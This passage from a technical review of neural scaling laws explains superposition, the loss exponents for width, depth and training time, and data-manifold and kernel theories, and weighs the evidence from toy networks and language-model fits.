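$$\max_{j \neq k} |W_j \cdot W_k| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

For three vectors in a plane, the bound is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. The three arrows in the earlier example of superposition reach it, so no other arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap. For 50,000 vectors at a width of 4,096, the bound is $\sqrt{45{,}904/(4{,}096 \times 49{,}999)}$, or about 0.015. If every pair overlapped by that amount, the angle between any two vectors would be within one degree of a right angle.

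When n is much larger than m, the bound on the mean squared overlap is close to 1/m and hardly depends on the number of features. Doubling the width then halves the mean squared overlap. Random directions do almost as well as the best arrangement, because their mean squared overlap is exactly 1/m. At a width of 4,096 that is 0.000244, and the lower bound for 50,000 vectors is 0.000224, only 8% less. So the 1/m scaling doesn't depend on training finding an especially good arrangement.

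Liu and colleagues explain in their conference slides that the mean squared overlap among a large, fixed number of vectors shrinks only as 1/m, where m is the width. This is compatible with the number of nearly perpendicular directions growing exponentially with m, because that growth assumes a fixed tolerated overlap.

### From overlaps to a loss proportional to 1/m

A false reading contributes its square to the loss. If the network passed on all its false readings unchanged, the loss from interference would be proportional to the mean squared overlap, and so to $1/m$. The ReLU and the biases remove many of these readings, but an informal argument suggests that they do not change the scaling. A useful bias is about as large as a typical overlap. A smaller one would let most of the interference through, and a larger one would distort true readings for no benefit. Typical overlaps shrink as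 $1/\sqrt{m}$, so when the width $m$ quadruples, overlaps and biases both halve. The remaining errors therefore also halve, and their squares fall to a quarter.

Liu and colleagues could not solve for the vectors that minimize the loss, so their argument is not a proof. It alternates between simple geometric assumptions and measurements on trained networks. The vectors in these networks had some structure that random directions lack. More frequent features tended to have vectors slightly longer than 1, and these vectors overlapped with one another by nearly equal amounts. Equal overlaps suit a network with biases because one cut-off can remove them all. A set of vectors in which every overlap equals the lower bound is called an equiangular tight frame, and in m dimensions it has at most m(m + 1)/2 members. The trained networks had around m²/2 of the longer vectors, close to this maximum.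 The vectors of rarer features were harder to describe, but the mean squared overlap across all features still scaled as 1/m, even where it was somewhat larger than 1/m.

The best evidence for the argument comes from the runs with 10,240 features, which used three very different frequency distributions. In strong superposition, the width exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 0.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline. In weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies produced a power-law loss. For α = 0.2, doubling the width should cut the loss by 13% in weak superposition and by 50% in strong superposition. The loss was also much lower in strong superposition. The fits look slightly better than they should because, for two of the three distributions, they leave out the two narrowest networks, where the curve was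 not yet straight.

The strong superposition explanation therefore requires only that the data contain many sparse features whose frequencies are not too unequal, whereas the quantization model assumes a power law in the data.

### Skewed frequencies

The last condition matters because the exponent does not stay at 1 for every distribution. In the runs with 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues varied α from −1, where all features are equally frequent, to 1. The exponent was close to 1 up to an α of about 0.5, and beyond that it rose roughly as 2α. A compact summary of the measurements is

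$$L \propto m^{-\max(1,\,2\alpha)}$$

This rule describes what the researchers observed in small networks. It is not a theorem, although they do offer a conjecture about where the 2α comes from. Suppose the m²/2 most frequent features fit into a nearly ideal arrangement and add almost nothing to the loss. The network squeezes the others into a small region, where they interfere with each other so strongly that extra width barely helps them. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of these other features:

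$$\sum_{k > m^2/2} p_k \;\propto\; (m^2)^{-\alpha} = m^{-2\alpha}$$

This is the quanta sum again, with m²/2 items learned instead of m.

The conjecture doesn't explain why the *larger* exponent should apply. If the frequent features contribute a loss proportional to 1/m and the rare ones a loss proportional to $m^{-2\alpha}$, the term that falls more slowly eventually dominates the sum, so the exponent would be the smaller of 1 and 2α. To get the observed rule, the frequent features have to contribute almost no loss when frequencies are skewed, and the rare ones have to contribute less loss than the conjecture's worst case when frequencies aren't skewed.

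Another experiment suggests that this explanation is too simple. Liu and colleagues trained networks with widths m from 50 to 150, so that m²/2 was larger than the number of features and none should have been left over. The exponent stayed around 1 for small α, as expected, but still rose above 1 for large α, though not quite to 2α. They suspect that the overlaps of the most frequent features shrink faster than 1/m, which would help networks trained on skewed data because these features contribute most to the loss. Testing this properly would require solving the toy model.

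### The transition from partial to full representation

Liu and colleagues imposed strong superposition by pushing every vector towards length 1, so their experiments do not show that a network would reach it on its own. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same toy model without weight decay, positive or negative. Two of the three researchers also worked on the original result, so this is a follow-up and not an independent replication. Most of the new experiments used 10,000 equally frequent features.

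In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors close to zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. Guo and colleagues describe this as a continuous phase transition because the fraction of features represented rises gradually to 1 and the loss scales differently on either side of the critical width. Below that width, the loss fell slowly as the network widened, and above it, the loss fell approximately as 1/m.

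Even the narrow networks represented more than m features. Guo and colleagues explain this by considering a network that has m features on perpendicular axes and adds one more on an axis already in use, pointing the opposite way. The addition helps whenever the new feature is active, which happens with probability p, and hurts only when both features on that axis are active, which happens with probability p² if they are independent. If features are sparse, the gain is much larger than the loss. The ideal form of weak superposition, in which the network stores m features perfectly and ignores the others, is therefore never the best solution for sparse, independent, equally frequent features. It appeared in the earlier experiments because weight decay enforced it. This counts against any reading of the quantization model in which each learned skill has its own dimension.

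The critical width comes from a similar comparison. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it costs less as the network gets wider, but more as the number of active features E grows, because each active feature adds interference. When many features are active but they are still a small share of the total, the two costs per feature are approximately

$$\text{ignored: } \frac{4}{3}\,\frac{E}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{represented: } \frac{2}{3}\,\frac{E^2}{nm}\,\ln\frac{n}{E}$$

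with the numerical factors for strengths drawn evenly between 0 and 2. The costs are of similar size when m is of the order of $E \ln(n/E)$. A more careful calculation allows for the interference that an extra feature causes in all the others, and for these strengths it puts the transition at $E \ln(n/E)$ itself. With 50 active features out of 10,000 this comes to 265. The trained networks had reached full representation by a width of 350, so the formula gives the right size but is not exact.

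The formula would put a hypothetical language model with a width of 4,096 and a million features in the phase of full representation as long as fewer than about 550 features were active at once. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how many are active at once, and its features are certainly not independent. Guo and colleagues suggest using the loss to estimate how many features language has.

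The follow-up also differs from the first paper on how the loss depends on E. Guo and colleagues found that below the critical width, the loss grows in proportion to E, because the model ignores more features when more are active. Above it, the loss grows roughly as E², because each extra active feature is one more value to recover and also adds noise to the others. Liu and colleagues had found that the loss was roughly proportional to E in strong superposition too, and concluded that sparsity changes the coefficient but not the exponent.

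The disagreement is fairly large. The earlier test covered values of E from 1 to about 7.5, with 1,000 features and a width of 63. Over this range, proportional growth would multiply the loss by about 7.5, whereas the newer formula would multiply it by about 40. However, the formula assumes that many features are active at once, so it is unreliable at the lower end of the range. The earlier test also used unequal frequencies and pushed the vectors towards length 1. Guo and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. In both papers, the loss falls as 1/m once a network represents everything, but how sparsity affects the coefficient remains unsettled.

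The transition is clear only when frequencies are fairly even. With moderately unequal frequencies, Guo and colleagues found that the critical width increases, because rare features are the last to gain a vector. The loss decreases, because frequent features take up more of the space and suffer less interference. Once frequencies fall faster than about 1/k (α above 0), vector lengths decline gradually with rank, with no boundary between features that the network represents and features that it doesn't. The quantization model needs α above 0 for the frequencies of its unlimited list of quanta to add up to 1, but in that range "learned or not learned" does not describe the toy model's features well.

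### Evidence from language models

To connect the toy model with real networks, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix, which has one row of $m$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These rows correspond to the vectors $W_k$ in the toy model. The dot product of a row with the hidden state is that token's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

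The toy model uses squared error and language models use cross-entropy, so the researchers had to show that cross-entropy also depends on squared overlaps. They assumed that the hidden state points exactly along the row of the correct token i and has length 1. The loss on that token is then

$$L_i = \ln\Big[1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp\Big(\frac{W_i \cdot W_j}{|W_i|} - |W_i|\Big)\Big]$$

If the overlaps are small, each exponential is approximately a constant plus a term proportional to the overlap and a term proportional to its square. The linear terms mostly cancel because some overlaps are positive and others negative. The remainder reflects words that can follow the same text, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", and should not depend much on width. The squared terms cannot cancel, and they shrink as 1/m if the rows stay the same length in wider models, as they roughly did in the models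 studied.

These models came from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. Every token had a row of nonzero length, and the vocabularies were far larger than the widths, so all the models were in strong superposition by the toy model's criterion. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them. Token frequencies fell approximately as 1/k, or α ≈ 0, well inside the range where the toy model has an exponent of 1.

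They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted it with a power of the width plus a floor. The fit used one exponent and one coefficient for all models, but a separate floor for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred the width exponent without new measurements. A later refit of the Chinchilla data gave a parameter exponent of 0.35, and N grew as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying the two gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

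Both estimates are slightly below 1, by about twice their stated uncertainty. One reason may be that wider models are usually also deeper, so a fit on width alone mixes the effects of width and depth. When Liu and colleagues added a separate term for depth, the width exponent rose to 0.98. Such a term could also explain why Kaplan and colleagues saw so little change when they exchanged width for depth at a constant parameter count.

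The estimates are much harder to reconcile with weak superposition, at least if tokens are the relevant features. If frequencies are proportional to 1/k, a network that stored only the m most frequent of n tokens would have a loss proportional to ln(n/m), which is not a power law. For a vocabulary of 50,000, this loss would fall by 18% when the width doubled from 1,024 to 2,048, and by 28% when it doubled from 4,096 to 8,192. An exponent of 0.91 implies a 47% cut for every doubling.

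In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that these measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix, but object that the measurements do not identify what makes the loss fall with scale throughout the network. Dozens of layers between the input and the output matrix compute what should come next, and the toy model contains none of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in these layers must add its own loss.

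Another reason the measurements of the output matrix are weaker evidence than they seem is that an untrained output matrix filled with random numbers would pass the same test. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and all the rows of such a matrix would have nonzero length. The test can rule out rows that bunch together in a few directions, but it cannot show that overlaps between rows are what limits a trained model's predictions.

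That leaves the exponent of the loss as the main evidence, but superposition is not the only possible source of an exponent near 1. If many neurons do the same job with independent errors, averaging them also gives an error proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues regard this as the opposite limit, in which a model has more neurons than the task needs. They think it is less relevant to language models, which have too few dimensions for their features. This is plausible, but the exponent can't confirm it, since both explanations predict the same value. Tokens may also be the wrong features to count. If a model's loss depends on abstract features whose frequencies are unknown, we can't tell whether their α is below 0.5, where the toy model gives an exponent of 1.

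Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss *changes* when researchers alter the width or the statistics of the features. Guo and colleagues cite one early result of this type from Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow networks to imitate a larger language model. When a network's width was below a critical value, its loss stopped at a floor. This critical width scaled as $E \ln(n/E)$, as it does in the toy model.

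The lower bound on overlaps reaches zero when the width m equals the number of features n, because every feature can then have a perpendicular direction. If tokens are the features that matter, the part of the loss that depends on width should depart from its power law and vanish as the width approaches the vocabulary size. Liu and colleagues note that the power law could continue past this width if language contains more independent features than tokens. That result would count against treating tokens as features, but it would leave open whether interference causes the loss. Testing this with a vocabulary of 50,000 would require a model about twelve times as wide as one with a width of 4,096, but a researcher could instead train small models with a much smaller vocabulary.

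## Fixed exponents for width, depth and training time

Superposition can at best explain how loss depends on width. A language model's limited depth and training time also add to its loss. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) combine the width law with a mechanism for each of these two limits. They conclude that generic properties of the network and the task fix the exponents, while the details of the data and architecture mostly change the coefficients.

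Liu and Gore hypothesize that current language models belong to a single universality class, a term from statistical physics for a group of very different systems that share the same exponents because only a few broad properties matter. In this class, loss falls as 1/m with width m, as 1/ℓ with depth ℓ, and as the −1/3 power of training time. By contrast, every exponent in the quantization model depends on α, so a change in the data could make any of these curves steeper.

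The exponents are fixed only within limits. In the toy model of superposition, the width exponent rose above 1 when feature frequencies were very skewed, and Liu and Gore expect other classes to exist.

### Depth and the averaging of errors

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state and passes on the sum. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, distinguish three ways in which a network could use its layers:

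- In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features out of those from the layer before.
- In procedural assembly, the layers are small steps along a smooth path, as in the numerical solution of a differential equation.
- In ensemble averaging, every layer makes its own rough estimate of the whole change that the hidden state needs, and the errors partly cancel.

The 1/ℓ law comes from averaging errors across layers. If each of ℓ layers supplies 1/ℓ of the total change, its error is also of order 1/ℓ. If these errors are independent, the squared error in the final hidden state is about ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss is proportional to this squared error, so it falls as 1/ℓ.

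Loss would fall much faster with depth if the path were smooth. A straight step of length 1/ℓ deviates from a smooth curve by about 1/ℓ². If the errors from the ℓ steps are independent, their squares add up to ℓ × 1/ℓ⁴ = 1/ℓ³, so doubling the depth would cut this part of the loss to an eighth, compared with half under averaging.

The researchers produced both laws in a small network without attention. They trained student networks with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce targets generated by a 128-layer teacher network with fixed random weights. Teacher and students had the same width, so only depth limited the students. When all the teacher's layers shared weights, its hidden states followed a smooth path, and the depth exponent rose to about 3 as training converged. The exponent stayed near 1 when each layer had its own random weights, which made the path as jagged as a random walk. A more accurate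 stepping method raised the exponent to about 4 on the smooth path but left it near 1 on the jagged one, as expected if the students were averaging.

To see which case applies to language models, Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer of the Pythia models turns the hidden state. In the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers made similar small turns for 99.6% of tokens. The turns were smaller in deeper models, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. This counts against compositional assembly for most layers, because under compositional assembly extra layers would add new stages of processing and leave the early ones unchanged. Layers may still form a few groups with different functions. When the researchers traced how the 12-billion-parameter model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they found one group of layers that retrieved facts about the building and a later group that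 selected the city. They suggest that deeper models mainly have larger groups.

The evidence for averaging rather than a smooth path is weaker. Successive updates in the language models pointed in largely unrelated directions, but the angles between updates were also far from zero in students that had learned a smooth path. A fit to the Chinchilla runs gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, clearly below 3. However, the smooth toy networks also had an exponent near 1 until training converged, and sharply peaked target distributions delayed convergence by orders of magnitude. The researchers set these unconverged networks aside because they wanted the exponent of fully trained ones. Language models learn fairly peaked distributions and usually stop training well before convergence, so an exponent near 1 could also come from a smooth path learned imperfectly.

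The depth study also left open why layers resemble one another. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, suggest the reason is softmax attention, which lets every layer focus on the relevant tokens. They gave small networks a list of inputs with numerical labels, followed by a new input. The correct answer was the average label of the two listed inputs most similar to the new one. With softmax attention, the loss above its floor fell roughly as 1/ℓ, regardless of how much the variance of the data differed between directions. With linear attention, which cannot focus on particular tokens like this, adding layers beyond the first one or two did not reduce the loss.

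Their analysis uses an exact identity for the squared error of an average of ℓ predictions:

$$\text{error} = C + \frac{A - C}{\ell}$$

Here A is the average squared error of one prediction, and C is the average product of the errors of two different predictions. C measures the error that the layers share, which averaging cannot remove. The network in the main experiment has averaging built in, because every layer receives the same unchanged context and the output averages their predictions. This makes the result less surprising than it looks, but the experiment also shows that softmax layers continue to make different errors as depth grows, whatever the data. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/ℓ scaling in networks closer to standard transformers.

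### Training time and sharp predictions

The mechanism for training time starts from the softmax at the end of a language model. To give one token a probability near 1, the model must score that token far above the others, so the model's weights have to grow. They grow ever more slowly because examples the model already predicts confidently contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this in a one-layer student that learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The student's weights soon pointed in the same directions as the teacher's and after that mainly grew. Let β be the spread (standard deviation) of the student's scores, and τ the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. (This τ is a measure of training time, unlike the τ examples that a quantum needs in the quantization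 model.) The law then follows in three steps:

1. The student is unsure only about inputs where the two best options are nearly tied, with a gap of less than about 1/β in the underlying scores. If near-ties of every size occur in the data, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss: L ≈ c/β.
2. Training increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, −dL/dβ = c/β². Hence dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β².
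3. Integrating gives β³ ∝ τ, so β grows as $\tau^{1/3}$ and the loss falls as $\tau^{-1/3}$.

Halving this part of the loss therefore takes eight times as much training. The derivation applies only while β is large but still well below the teacher's spread. When the target probabilities were fairly even, the loss fell exponentially rather than as a power law.

The loss still approached the −1/3 law when the researchers gave the inputs, or in other runs the teacher's weights, variances that fell as a power of rank. They then removed the softmax and trained on the squared error of the scores. With equal input variances, the loss now decayed exponentially. For variances falling as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the predicted exponent was α/(α+1), the same formula that the quantization model gives for training steps. The run with α = 1 came close to the predicted 1/2. In these networks at least, the data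 determined the exponent only when the softmax was removed.

The language-model evidence supports the exponent better than it supports the mechanism. In four Pythia models, the fitted time exponents were between 0.31 and 0.37. With a separate floor subtracted for each model, the four curves nearly coincided when plotted against τ, but matched less closely when plotted against the number of steps. OLMo-2, another family of open models, gave similar results. But the spread of Pythia's output scores stopped growing during training while the loss kept falling. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to weights changing direction, which their theory does not cover.

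Language may also not be peaked enough for a power law. They estimate that the scores behind next-token probabilities have an equivalent spread of at least 6.9, and the threshold for the power-law regime is roughly 4.6. The student's spread has to be well above that threshold and well below the target's, so a target spread near 6.9 would leave very little room for a power law. The calculation assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, which isn't true of real scores.

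In a follow-up, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) put a second softmax inside a toy network and found the same exponent when either softmax had to learn peaked distributions. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the law doesn't require cross-entropy. In Pythia, the scores in some attention heads kept growing with an exponent near 1/3, unlike those in the output layer. These results make the exponent look more robust, but measuring 1/3 therefore can't show which part of the network produces it.

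Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), an independent group at Leipzig, derived the law for a classifier whose examples each have one correct label in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*. They found that late in training, only examples in shrinking strips around the boundaries between classes still matter. The share of wrong answers also falls with an exponent of 1/3, and lowering the learning rate during training can raise this exponent towards 1/2 while slowing the fall in loss. They warn that uncertain or noisy labels can mask the law. This could limit how far the theory applies to language models, because in many contexts several next tokens are reasonable. They see their mechanism as complementing explanations based on the data.

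### The combined formula

Liu and Gore add the three terms to the irreducible loss:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + c_\tau\,\tau^{-1/3}$$

They expect the terms to be additive in large, well-trained models, where interactions between them should be small. They do not derive this, and the depth exponent changed during training in the toy experiments, which is a reason for caution.

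For a fixed number of parameters, the formula implies a best shape. Substituting $\ell = N/(12m^2)$ into the width and depth terms gives

$$\frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{12\,c_\ell\,m^2}{N}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives $m^3 = N c_m/(24 c_\ell)$. Replacing N by $12m^2\ell$ again leaves

$$\frac{m}{\ell} = \frac{c_m}{2c_\ell}$$

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion, and the coefficients alone set the ratio. At this shape the width term is twice the depth term. Since m and ℓ both grow as $N^{1/3}$, the two terms combine into a single parameter law:

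$$\frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} = \frac{c_N}{N^{1/3}}, \qquad c_N = 3^{4/3}\,c_m^{2/3}\,c_\ell^{1/3}$$

The predicted exponent of 1/3 is very close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

The next step is to replace training time by data. If a model sees each token once, and the batch size and learning-rate schedule are comparable across runs, D is proportional to τ and the time term becomes $c_D/D^{1/3}$. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so at fixed compute a 1% larger model has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. Because both terms have the same exponent, the best split makes them equal:

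$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{c_D}{c_N}\right)^3$$

This is the Chinchilla rule that parameters N and tokens D should grow in proportion, so both grow as $C^{1/2}$. The reducible loss then falls as $C^{-1/6}$. Half of that loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

With an exponent of 1/6, halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. Lowering the compute coefficient by 10% reduces the compute needed to reach any given loss by 47%. This is why Liu and Gore think researchers should now study the coefficients. They cite the optimizer Muon, which appears to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much.

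### The fits to language models

Liu and Gore fitted their formulas to three model families. In the main fits they fixed every exponent at its theoretical value and estimated only the coefficients and the floor. As a check, they repeated some of the fits with free exponents.

| Model family | Data left out | Exponents when free |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (8 models, 13 checkpoints each) | First one or two checkpoints of each model; the two smallest models for width and depth | Time: 0.31 to 0.37 in four models |
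| Chinchilla (245 runs) | The 10 runs with the fewest tokens | Width: 0.87 ± 0.06; depth: 0.97 ± 0.20; data: 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer (404 runs) | The 80 runs with the highest loss | Parameters: 0.30 ± 0.01; data: 0.349 ± 0.009 |

Pythia is a good test of the time law but not of the width and depth laws. Only six models remained to determine a width coefficient, a depth coefficient and a floor, and their depths ranged from 16 to 36 layers. Many curves would fit about as well as 1/ℓ over such a narrow range. Liu and Gore acknowledge that Pythia's width and depth results are less conclusive.

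The Chinchilla runs cover many more shapes. When the exponents are fitted freely to these runs, they are near the predicted values, although the width exponent is about two standard errors below 1. Farseer's models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so fitting them tests the combined parameter law but cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Their fitted parameter exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3.

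The choice of data points can change an exponent by more than its error bar. The earlier depth study used the same reconstructed Chinchilla data but left out the 40 runs with the highest loss, and found exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data. The data exponent differs by 0.04 between the two fits, four times its stated error. In the newer fits, Liu and Gore chose how many points to remove by minimizing the average standard error of the fitted values. Excluding runs that have barely trained is reasonable because the theory concerns large, well-trained models, but this rule favours the points that best follow the assumed formula.

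The best model size grew with compute, $C$, as $C^{0.51}$ for Chinchilla and $C^{0.52}$ for Farseer, close to the predicted $C^{1/2}$. This is only partly an independent test, because Liu and Gore had already assumed exponents of 1/3 when they located the best model size at each level of compute.

The coefficients are less certain than the exponents. The formula for the best D/N cubes the ratio of two coefficients, which magnifies small errors. For Chinchilla, the fit with separate width and depth terms gives about 36 tokens per parameter, while the simpler fit on N and D to the same 235 runs gives about 24.

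Three independently trained model families have data exponents near 1/3, which is fairly strong evidence for a common law in ordinary language models. This is little evidence that the exponents would stay the same on different data, because none of these fits varied the training text while keeping the network fixed.

### Steps, unique data and rival theories

Liu and Gore infer that the number of steps, rather than the supply of unique data, may limit pretraining. In their theory, progress slows because gradients shrink, which would happen even with unlimited text. Loss falls with D only because each step of single-pass training uses new tokens. They suggest that more steps on the same data might lower the loss further once the dataset is large and varied enough.

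This would make a shortage of text less serious, but there is little evidence for it. The derivation uses the average gradient over all possible inputs, which a small dataset cannot provide however many times it is reused. Single-pass runs can't separate the effect of more steps from that of more unique tokens, because the two increase together. The closest experiment in the time-scaling paper trained a small classifier on the same 60,000 images of handwritten digits at every step. Its training loss fell with an exponent of 0.35, but this doesn't show that repetition helps with new images. The quantization model predicts that repetition eventually stops helping with new data, because a network cannot learn a quantum that appears in too few distinct examples. Training for longer on a fixed collection of text and tracking the loss on unseen text would test the two accounts against each other.

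Liu and Gore say the mainstream view is that power laws in the data cause power laws in the loss, and they accept that such theories may be right in their own regime. One theory based on the statistics of language predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which they say agrees with early training. To reconcile this range with an exponent of 1/3, they propose that a model's predictions are fairly flat at first, so the softmax is nearly linear and the data determine the exponent. The exponent should then move towards 1/3 as the predictions sharpen. This could be tested within a single training run, but the test would need the early checkpoints that the fits leave out. Liu and Gore do not yet know what determines the boundary between the two regimes.

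## Explanations from the statistics and geometry of data

In the theories that Liu and Gore call mainstream, the data determine the scaling exponents. Their main attraction is that they start from quantities a researcher can measure, such as the number of dimensions in which the data vary, or the distance at which two words in a text are still correlated. The researcher doesn't first have to list a network's skills or count its features.

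### Fitting a function on a data manifold

An image with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but real images fill very little of that space. Photographs of a chair on a turntable differ only in angle, so they lie along a curve. The intrinsic dimension d of a dataset is the number of independent ways its examples vary, and the data manifold is the curved d-dimensional surface on which they lie. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a network maps its inputs onto such a surface, keeping only the variation that matters for the task, and then uses its parameters to approximate the right answer piece by piece across the surface.

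A one-dimensional example shows how the error shrinks. Suppose we approximate the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 by straight segments that join points on the curve. With ten segments, the largest error is 0.0025. With twenty it is 0.000625, a quarter as much, so the squared error falls to a sixteenth. In d dimensions, halving the side of every piece takes $2^d$ times as many pieces. If s is the side length and the number of pieces is proportional to N, then

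$$N \propto s^{-d}, \qquad \text{error} \propto s^2, \qquad L \propto s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}$$

The 4 in the exponent applies to ReLU networks because they compute piecewise linear functions. A model that assigned only a constant to each piece would have an error proportional to s and an exponent of 2/d. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent as squared error because, near its minimum, it grows with the square of the error in the predictions.

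With d = 40 the exponent is 0.1, and halving the size of the pieces takes about a trillion times as many parameters. This could explain why scaling laws hold over so many orders of magnitude, because even an enormous increase in N shrinks the pieces only modestly. It could also explain why different architectures have similar exponents on the same data, if they all learn a surface of about the same dimension.

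Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. If D training examples lie on a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is typically proportional to $D^{-1/d}$. A network that interpolates between examples therefore has a data exponent of 4/d as well.

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan measured d independently of the exponent. They estimated it from the vectors in a trained network's last hidden layer, using the ratio of each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. This is a quarter of the points in two dimensions, but only about one in a thousand in ten. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d above that.

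The best evidence comes from student networks that learned to imitate a random teacher network with 2 to 19 inputs. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α, where α here is the fitted parameter exponent. Sharma and Kaplan also tried a target that was the sum of two functions, one of three inputs and one of six others. A network can fit the two functions separately, so the harder one should set the exponent, and it did, even though the measured dimension of the whole dataset was close to the sum of the two functions' dimensions.

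Results on real data are mixed. The formula fitted results from a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but the power laws on three other image collections were less clean. Bahri and colleagues also found the relation "less clear" on standard image datasets than with teacher networks. Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions for the smallest GPT-2 model, whereas the formula gives about 53 for the exponent of 0.076 from the 2020 scaling laws.

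They do not count this as a failure, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent. A function with special structure can be easier to fit than a generic one of the same dimension. But a dimension of 90 gives a bound of 0.044, which both 0.076 and the 0.34 measured by Hoffmann and colleagues satisfy. An exact match with 0.34 would require about 12 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan also found that the tokens of a single 1,024-token passage occupied only about 7 dimensions, which suggests that no single number describes the geometry of language. The theory's predictions have held in experiments where the researchers controlled the dimension, but it has not yet made a sharp prediction for language models.

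### Eigenmodes learned in order of eigenvalue

Kernel theories reach a similar result with a method that allows exact calculation. A kernel is a fixed measure of the similarity between two inputs. Kernel regression predicts the value for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Every kernel has eigenmodes, which are fixed patterns over the space of inputs, like the fundamental tone and overtones of a string. Each eigenmode has an eigenvalue that measures its weight in the kernel. The function to be learned is a mixture of these patterns, and learning it means estimating how much of each pattern it contains.

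Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, showed that the average squared error is a sum with one term per mode. Apart from a factor common to all modes, the fraction of mode k's error that remains after D examples is approximately

$$\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_k D}{\kappa}\right)^{-2}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue and κ is a quantity that depends on D but not on k. The learner has mostly learned the modes whose eigenvalues are well above κ/D and has hardly started on those well below it. The order of learning, which Michaud and colleagues had to assume for quanta, follows here from the mathematics. The same equations imply that a learner that fits its training data exactly has learned the equivalent of D modes from D examples.

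Bahri and colleagues worked out the scaling law for eigenvalues that fall with rank as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. In the simplest case, where the learner has captured the first D modes and none of the others, the loss is

$$L(D) \;\propto\; \sum_{k=D+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{D^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This sum has the same form as the sum over unlearned quanta, with eigenvalues in place of use frequencies. A more general calculation gave the same exponent, as did the corresponding calculation for parameters. The data exponent is smaller in the quantization model, at α/(α+1), because each example carries information about a single quantum, whereas a kernel learner gets some information about every mode from every example.

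Geometry partly explains the eigenvalues. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of wave patterns with frequency up to f grows as $f^d$, so the kth pattern has a frequency of about $k^{1/d}$. A smooth kernel gives little weight to high frequencies. If the kernel is t times differentiable, its eigenvalues fall at least as fast as $k^{-(1+t/d)}$. When they fall at exactly this rate, the exponent α equals t/d, which is again inversely proportional to the dimension of the data.

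Smoothness implies only this limit, so Bahri and colleagues still assume that realistic data produce a power law. This assumption is easier to check than its counterpart in the quantization model, because anyone with a dataset and a kernel can compute the eigenvalues. Bahri and colleagues computed them for images of handwritten digits, using kernels derived from random networks. The eigenvalues fell approximately as a power law, and their rate of decline agreed with the exponents for how loss scales with both data and parameters.

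Kernel learning can also look stepwise. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with d large, many modes share the same eigenvalue. Bordelon and colleagues showed that the learner then needs on the order of d examples to learn the linear part of the target, d² for the quadratic part and d³ for the cubic part. In the limit of very large d, it finishes learning each part before it starts on the next. Distinct stages in a learning curve are therefore not enough to show that a network is acquiring discrete skills.

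This applies to neural networks because an infinitely wide network with suitable initial weights learns exactly as kernel regression does. The network's structure and initial weights determine the kernel, which is called the neural tangent kernel. Bordelon and colleagues found that their formulas predicted the learning curves of wide networks well on both artificial data and handwritten digits.

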